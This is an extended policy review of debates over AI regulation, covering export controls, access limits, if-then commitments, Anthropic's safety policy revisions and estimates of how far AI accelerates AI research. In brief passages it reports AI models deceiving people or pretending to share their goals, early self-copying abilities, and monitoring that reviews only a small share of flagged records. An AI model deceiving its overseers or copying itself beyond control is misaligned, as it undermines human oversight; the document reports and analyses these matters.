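The AI Futures Project doubts that wider access would help governments respond to a crisis. A government trying to cut off money to terrorists would find a few large banks easier to deal with than thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both analogies have some force. Variety helps a society survive a fault in one system, while having few suppliers makes it easier to stop a particular group from using any of them. The project also doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, because it expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do.

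### The price of extraordinary measures

The journalist Derek Thompson questioned the "normal" label in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), arguing that AI's unforeseen abilities could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three marks of an extraordinary intervention. The first is that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, especially when milder alternatives exist. The second is that it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. The third is that it bypasses normal government through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

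They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet limiting their spread has still taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. AI has no comparable ingredient, and rivals can match the best models within months. Governments that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually the movements of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these restrictions.

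In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) similarly compares AI with nuclear technology and DNA synthesis. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants, and companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, but a dangerous training run looks like ordinary computing from outside. His claim that "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory" is true of small models, but the largest training runs still need huge data centres. Koonin also doubts that rival states would keep to a treaty as AI became more important to military power.

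Kapoor and Narayanan also give two historical examples of overreach. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The final law applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. These cases show that governments can misjudge a new technology. But courts and later administrations lifted the encryption rules, so extraordinary powers need not be permanent.

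The May essay concedes that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI immediately even if a hospital may take years to adopt it. The risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders often have the advantage because they can test their own systems with the same tools, and with better access. But they recall that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. They accept that restricting access might help briefly, and regard some voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention. By September they had concluded that they had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks, and that the danger called for urgent action.

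A month after the May essay, the US government's actions tested the argument. The June executive order setting up the voluntary reviews asked companies for access to new models up to 30 days before their release to other partners, and said it created no mandatory licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department placed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the controls forced both models out of public access. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reports that cyber defenders had been eager to use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as capable.

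The controls had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention, and they show one drawback of such interventions, because they kept a defensive tool from defenders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. But this is also an argument for planning, because companies could have known what to expect if the rules had been written and debated beforehand.

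### Why access limits weaken with time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restrictions would fail even if they worked well at first. She distinguishes two targets for policy. One is the frontier, the most advanced models at any given time, which cost more and more to build. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Once somebody has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls rapidly.

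Suppose the first model with a dangerous skill costs $100 million to train. Better algorithms alone might cut that cost to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues give for computing needs. With cheaper chips and other improvements as well, it might fall to a tenth each year. The $100 million and the faster rate are only illustrations.

| Years after the first model | Cost falls to a third each year | Cost falls to a tenth each year |
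|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $100 |

A criminal group with $100,000 could train such a model after a little over six years at the slower rate, or three years at the faster one. If chip controls made training ten times as expensive for the group, they would delay the group by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster one. To double the delay, the controls would have to make training a hundred times as expensive. A group that steals a finished model, or downloads an open one, avoids the training cost.

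Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would, in the same way, become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner still sees value in delay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train the operators of power and water systems, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports keeping new models private for months or years to lengthen the buffer, along with tests that forecast dangerous skills earlier.

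This brings her close to some supporters of nonproliferation, who often tell her, when she questions them, that they want only a temporary delay. She acknowledges that her argument has limits. If several threats arrived within a few years, she would not be confident of avoiding catastrophe. Her argument also does not apply to AI takeover, where the most advanced models are the concern and limits on very large computing clusters are more practical. It therefore does little to undermine the proposed treaty on superintelligence.

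### Permissionless innovation and the costs of early rules

A third group of sceptics argues from economic freedom. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to develop new technologies without asking for approval. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his rule, which is to let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and to use targeted laws against particular abuses. Winter and Bullock add that he would supplement existing law with "soft law", which encourages industry to regulate itself.

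Critics of restriction stress the benefits it delays. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that progress depends on taking risks, as the Wright brothers did. The magazine *Reason* adds that fewer experiments mean fewer chances to reduce existing dangers, such as road accidents. This reasoning justifies speed only when mistakes are small enough to learn from, and people disagree about whether that is true of advanced AI.

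Early rules may also define their subject badly. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) warned that American states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, and that dozens of different definitions of "high risk" AI would discourage development. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although software that scans forms is far less dangerous than software that decides claims. They add that a law that divided decisions only into "fully automated" and others would discourage companies from trying new forms of supervision that fall in between. But they think clear rules can also help, and cite small drones, whose use in the United States grew rapidly after the aviation authority set requirements in 2016.

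Large companies can comply with rules more easily because they can afford lawyers and auditors, so rules meant to restrain them may protect them from competitors. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes this argument against requiring approval before release. It adds that a safety certificate could create false confidence, since developers can't reliably predict their own models' failures. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money away from repairing weak computer systems. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but an approval system for the most advanced models would still give officials power over the few companies that build them.

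Thierer mostly wants the law to punish harmful uses after they occur. This works when investigators can trace the harm to its source, as they usually can after a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it has worked poorly for social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the companies' algorithms caused. It could not work for a harm that nobody survived. Thierer makes an exception for the most advanced models. He wants a federal standards agency and its AI centre to oversee their safety, and says Congress could give the agency and the centre more authority and money.

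### Who would pay for the defences

Building resilience is a form of planning, and most of it has to begin before an attack. Lawfare notes that a few weeks' notice might be enough to fix vulnerable software, but that vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Kapoor and Narayanan say in the May essay that defences "require investment and planning", and explain why governments neglect them. Restricting a company may take only one order from the president, while protecting thousands of hospitals and schools requires legislation, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government has a poor record at this.

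A serious weakness in the case for waiting is that governments may neither restrict AI nor pay for defences, which would leave society without either protection. The AI Futures Project argues that even people who expect transformative AI to be decades away should want to start preparing now. It compares the problem to antibiotic resistance, which earlier generations could have slowed by prescribing fewer antibiotics. The argument is strongest for cheap measures, because the benefits of very early work are uncertain.

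In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They announced a research organisation to work on resilience and measure AI's progress towards improving itself. They also wrote that existing institutions "need serious reforms", a larger task for governments than waiting for evidence might suggest.

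## The case for building government capacity now and deciding later

Governments would need inspectors to enforce a ban on superintelligence and engineers to build stronger defences. Winter and Bullock say the United States and the European Union struggle to hire people with the right expertise. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that governments should build this capacity first, avoid overregulating in the meantime, and regulate AI more strictly only if it becomes clear that they must.

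"Optionality" means keeping many choices open, and "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They reason that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over. This assumes that money hardly matters, which may be fair when the stakes are so high. But they would use political capital just as freely, and a government that uses it up on a useless measure may have none left for a better one.

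### What the argument assumes

A preview version of the essay lists Winter and Bullock's five assumptions:

- transformative AI might arrive within about ten years
- its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules
- nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it
- a technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight
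- building the institutions for that oversight takes years

The published version omits the claim about benefits, leaving four assumptions. This makes the argument acceptable to more people, since someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can still want a competent regulator. But Winter and Bullock still rely on a similar belief in the essay, where they would leave AI companies mostly free for now partly because new technologies have usually helped society in the long run. A reader who doubts that this will be true of AI could accept all four assumptions and still want restrictions as well.

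They oppose leaving AI to the market mainly because of their assumption about military uses. They argue that even libertarians would not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so people who think AI needs no new laws usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. They also warn companies that an unprepared government may regulate harshly and clumsily once the public sees how much is about to change.

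They object to early restriction because they think governments have been very bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to change once they exist. In April 2026 they saw no realistic chance that the United States or Europe would soon adopt a treaty against advanced AI or a moratorium on data centres. They therefore argue that supporters of such measures should also back capacity-building while campaigning for more.

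### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock start with two kinds of rules for gathering information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models, which lets outside researchers examine them. Reporting rules make companies send more sensitive facts to a government agency in confidence. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that covered safety tests and the protection of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They would later add audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

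Whistleblower channels would let the government learn what companies leave out of their reports. California law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. For example, it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone. California's newer law on advanced AI protects some disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by employees whose job is to deal with those risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell a suitable agency about "substantial and specific" dangers, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

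Laws also have to define which models they cover, and these definitions go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure would have required a new law, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update the definition. However, voters have less control over agencies. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure small companies.

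Governments also need people who can test models. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the American centre a firm legal basis and more money, and they suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

Finally, they want governments to write detailed security standards for AI companies and make compliance a condition of public contracts. Delaying a model's release achieves little if a foreign power has already stolen its weights.

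### Evidence before any harm

Capacity would be of limited use if officials could act only on harm that had already happened. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts to advise California on governing AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should rest on evidence, including evidence other than observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Officials can also learn from the history of other technologies, from simulations and from tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

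The nuclear example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it doesn't show how good the predictions about AI are. Physicists could predict an explosion from well-tested theory. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI testing has no comparable science behind it, and that some experts expect the gravest risks within months while others think they are decades away. They therefore recommend measures that produce more evidence, many of which resemble the process rules Casper and colleagues support. Bommasani and colleagues would also legally protect outside researchers who look for faults in models, and they suggest that existing regulators might handle some reported harms without new powers.

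Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". One reason to verify is the history of the energy industry. Energy companies' internal research documented the risks of climate change long before the worst harm, but the public could not rely on the companies to share the results. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

The evidence on AI changed while Bommasani and colleagues were writing. Between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. The finding was more than speculation, though nobody had been hurt. Bommasani and colleagues advise officials to ask about marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

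### How an if-then commitment works

If-then commitments link such evidence to a decision in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger in his example is that a chatbot could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

Karnofsky's commitment takes effect if a model could give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person is assumed to have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting advice on such weapons. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot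 do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

It is hard to find out whether a model has reached the trigger. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can do that safely. They could instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers use quicker tests, such as questions about biology, that are easier than building a weapon. A model that does badly on these tests is probably not dangerous, but one that does well might be, so the Carnegie Endowment essay suggests leaving a margin and adding protections when a model comes close to the trigger.

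If-then commitments, which require action only once a trigger is met, appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that sceptics should not object, because if they are right the trigger will never be met. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that researchers calling for "evidence-based policy" had proposed a very similar plan, which matches possible conditions to responses.

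But from a sceptic's point of view, the commitments still have drawbacks. Painter reports that one start-up of about 30 people feared it would have to stop all other work to meet the security requirements. He also says that the commitments have led companies to hire more safety and security staff, because managers realise that missing protections could one day delay a product.

### A trigger in practice

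Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By 2025 the policy required stronger protections if a model reached a stated threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. One threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that in May 2025, when the company was about to release Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model had reached this threshold but turned on the stricter protections anyway.

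Separate AI systems began screening questions and answers for dangerous weapons information and blocking it. The company also applied more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise any access to the weights, and the network limited how fast data could leave, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

So a written trigger led a company to act before any known harm, but Anthropic had written the trigger, run the tests and judged the results itself. It could also rewrite the rules. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), on 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that the stricter security had to stop. The company's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. A forum post that month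 was titled *Anthropic Is Quietly Backpedalling on Its Safety Commitments*.

A much larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and companies release more powerful models before such studies finish. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

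Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means very costly protections or a pause. They also point out that the policy had long contained an escape clause letting Anthropic relax its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. They were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. It still promises to delay its most powerful models in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

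In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the policy's new version, a critic argued that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment to pause. Defenders answered that the plan had always depended on regulation following. Karnofsky, who later led the work on the new version, had indeed written in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing for large profits. This is a good reason to put triggers into law. The law would also need skilled officials, since even the company could not tell whether its own model had crossed the line.

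### When preparation is the best choice

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when building capacity is better than waiting or restricting AI. Suppose a severe outcome has probability *p* and would cause a loss of 100 units in an unprepared society. Waiting loses nothing at first, so its expected loss is 100*p*. Building capacity costs 1 unit now and reduces the loss from a severe outcome to 60, for an expected loss of 1 + 60*p*. Restricting AI now gives up 15 units of benefits but reduces the loss from a severe outcome to 20, for an expected loss of 15 + 20*p*.

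Waiting and capacity cost the same when 100*p* = 1 + 60*p*, or *p* = 2.5%. Capacity and restriction cost the same when 1 + 60*p* = 15 + 20*p*, or *p* = 35%. Waiting is therefore best below 2.5%, capacity between 2.5% and 35%, and restriction above 35%.

If the government has the staff and the powers but usually acts too late, capacity might reduce the loss only to 90. Building capacity would then have an expected loss of 1 + 90*p* and be the best choice only when *p* is between 10% and 20%.

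| Probability of the severe outcome | Waiting | Capacity that acts in time | Capacity that acts too late | Restricting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 15.2 |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 15% | 15 | 10 | 14.5 | 18 |
| 30% | 30 | 19 | 28 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 31 | 46 | 25 |

Two people who both put the probability of the severe outcome at 30% could still disagree about what to do. One might favor building capacity because they expect a prepared government to act in time, while the other favors restriction because they expect it to act too late. If both put the probability at 5%, they would disagree over whether to build capacity or wait. The dispute is therefore as much about whether prepared governments could act in time as about how likely the severe outcome is. If preparation reduced the loss by only 5 units, it would never be the best choice.

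The estimate for restriction is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If rivals ignored the restriction and it reduced the loss only to 80, its expected cost would be 15 + 80*p*, which is always higher than the expected cost of capacity that acts in time. The calculation also treats the three policies as alternatives, although a government would need capacity to enforce a restriction.

### Objections from supporters of restriction

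People who want restrictions now can point out that a later government may get rid of the capacity. For example, the government abandoned the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, even though the companies had not objected to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock would prefer Congress to put such measures into law because laws are harder to reverse, but they are also harder to pass, and only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. They therefore want states to keep their own AI laws until a federal law replaces them, so that one decision in Washington cannot remove every source of information.

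The companies could also gain too much influence over the agency that oversees them. The best experts work at AI companies, and Britain's institute counts hiring from them as a measure of its success. These hires know what to look for, but they may sympathise with former colleagues or hope to return. Whistleblowers and outside auditors would give the agency other sources of information, though auditors may also want the companies' business.

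Even a capable agency might miss a trigger. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade. They use this to show that institutions cope badly with exponential growth, but it also counts against their proposal, because a specialised agency with plenty of data still got the trend wrong.

Another worry is that people will keep changing the trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people had written commitments in 2020, they would have promised to pause once AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things, and nobody paused. But people may also change a trigger because they have learned something. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter protections when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own, because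 it no longer thought this level of ability called for them. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a correction from an excuse. They could judge better if an independent body had to approve each change and publish its reasons.

### Objections from supporters of a free market

Libertarians fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Reporting duties could grow step by step, and Winter and Bullock's own plan moves from reports to audits. They admit that badly designed duties could become a burden, and rely on elected politicians to prevent this. They also argue that a well-informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency. The confusion over the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports this argument.

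Elected politicians may abuse the powers themselves. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, and for this reason they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. But they also want the White House to help supervise agencies, which offers little protection when the president's own administration commits the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article added that a Supreme Court ruling on 29 June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there. The objection is weaker against most of what Winter and Bullock propose, because a testing institute is much less open to abuse than a power to shut companies down.

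### When to use the option

Both groups can object that preparation may become a reason never to decide. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need "becomes clear", but Anthropic's experience suggests it may not. Preparation also uses up effort. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into tests and if-then commitments instead of direct efforts to slow AI down. Another replied that politicians had shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown.

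Dean Ball's change of mind is a small example of a trigger that worked. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he explains that he opposed SB 1047 because models could not yet reason well enough to worry him, and publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. OpenAI then released o1, a model that could check and correct its own reasoning. A few weeks of testing convinced him that it had changed, and he later supported California's next bill on advanced AI. He still opposes basing policy on breakthroughs that have not happened, because early rules lock in mistakes. A reader replied that inaction can also limit later choices, since Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become coarser, which could make sensible laws harder to pass.

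A legislature could make a similar promise by naming the evidence in advance and requiring an agency to say, by a fixed date, whether that evidence has appeared. The legislature would also have to decide what happens if the agency cannot tell. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stricter protections in that case, and a law could do the same. Developers would then have a reason to produce better evidence, although some would pay for protections for models that turned out to be harmless.

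## Whether AI can be foreseen, and whether there will be time to react

A law that specifies in advance what evidence would trigger it works only if lawmakers can guess what to look for and the evidence appears early enough to act on. People who want restrictions now generally trust foresight more than they trust governments to react quickly, while people who would rather wait mostly believe the opposite. Both beliefs can be partly tested, because forecasters have predicted AI developments by specific dates and past cases show how long governments take to respond.

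### What foresight can do

The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts much of the case against predicting how a technology will affect society. The effects depend on the laws, businesses and habits of the people who adopt it, and people keep finding uses that its designers never planned, so forecasters who consider only the technology itself go wrong. Lazar's examples include the early fear that online recommendations would trap everyone in "echo chambers", and the claim that targeted advertising would let companies control people. The reality was more complicated, and research suggests that such advertising has modest effects, if any. He makes the same criticism of arguments that superintelligence would end human life no matter what kind of world it arrived in.

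But Lazar thinks society cannot do without anticipation. If a technology could do serious harm before anyone has a remedy, its designers have to guess at the harm while they can still change the design. Anticipation matters most when progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, the outcome could be very good or very bad, and somebody has the means to influence it. Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he admits the second is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but he answers that a company can give a new model to billions of people through a software update.

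Lazar's main example is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems would treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly if organisations carelessly let them make decisions about people. They also proposed corrections and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix. The harm so far has been smaller than their work might have led readers to fear, and Lazar gives them much of the credit. He may be right, but the harm would also have been small if people had exaggerated the danger from the start. To find out, one would have to compare, for instance, companies that took the researchers' advice with companies that ignored it.

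Lazar recommends staying within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from current AI and institutions. Within it, he would look for particular hazards without predicting the overall outcome. For example, AI agents that act for their users will enter an economy already dominated by large online platforms, so they will probably concentrate power further unless something counteracts this.

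Lazar suspects that even transformative AI lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble today's systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a broadly similar world. That assumption is weakest for an intelligence explosion, in which the systems and the world might both change greatly within a few years. He acknowledges that experts disagree about where the horizon lies.

### How dated predictions have fared

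In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and its main figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. People who extended this trend underestimated progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later. Doubling every seven months would have turned four minutes into only about 43. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, which means doubling roughly every three and a half months.

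*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four other forecasters published in April 2025, assumed that this growth would speed up and lead to superintelligence within a few years. The forum writer sorenj wrote in *sorenj's Shortform* that the second half of 2025 had felt slower than the scenario, and that Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts later. By METR's measure, though, progress was still close to what the scenario had predicted.

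The *AI 2027* scenario looks much less accurate when compared with data from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI in their own companies to examine the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The lengths implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those the companies reported. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimated a task length of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, but his ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's.

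The gap exists partly because people were measuring different things. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while employees' requests are often vague. Critics told Naam that some of those requests may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Still, anyone who used *AI 2027* to plan for AI's effect on real research would have expected far too much by late 2026.

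*AI as Normal Technology* contains few dated predictions, and twenty months is too short a time to refute its central claim that adoption will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted misjudging companies' caution and AI's progress at cyberattacks, but their warning that test scores exaggerate usefulness has held up better. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code by AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

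So forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate how quickly it would become able to do a whole job. This complicates planning, because some dangers depend on a single skill, such as finding software flaws, while others, such as an intelligence explosion, require AI to do nearly all of a complicated job.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. By May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code approved for its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent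 reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In September, Anthropic proposed a broader index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates the share of the company's research and development that AI leads while people give high-level instructions and supervise. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), an article about a Cambridge paper that cites the figures.

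IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. The increase is very large, though a grader made by Anthropic could easily share the company's blind spots.

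Human attention limits how much AI agents speed up research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Safety checks face the same limit. IT之家 reports that monitoring software flags about 100,000 conversation records for closer inspection each week, but only about 50 reach a person.

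A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why the remaining human work matters so much. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest continues at its old pace, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It could go up to five times as fast if AI did 80%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few per cent. Both sides can cite the same data as support, because slow overall progress today is consistent with a sudden jump later and also with AI never managing the last few per cent.

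### Whether AI progress is getting faster

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. *AI 2027* was fairly close to this estimate, as it described a company whose algorithms improved 50% faster with AI's help by early 2026.

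Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers together was 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist comments on METR's result and offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025. If Anthropic had simply adopted the same training method on a large scale later than OpenAI, its acceleration would be a one-time gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has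 sped up* supports the first part of this account. It found that the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no such change in one of four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

A more dramatic figure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, uses data from OpenAI, which tested 13 models on its own unpublished code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in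 the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

This does not mean that AI became useful seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not reflect this stage. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem.

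The sudden drop may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, people did most of the work behind the drop, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The period after the break covers less than a year of models, which is too little to rule this out.

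### Whether AI can do the inventive part

An intelligence explosion would also require AI to think of new methods and tell which work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this for Epoch AI by asking two models to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently found a good method that neither model had seen, and each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to try to match it.

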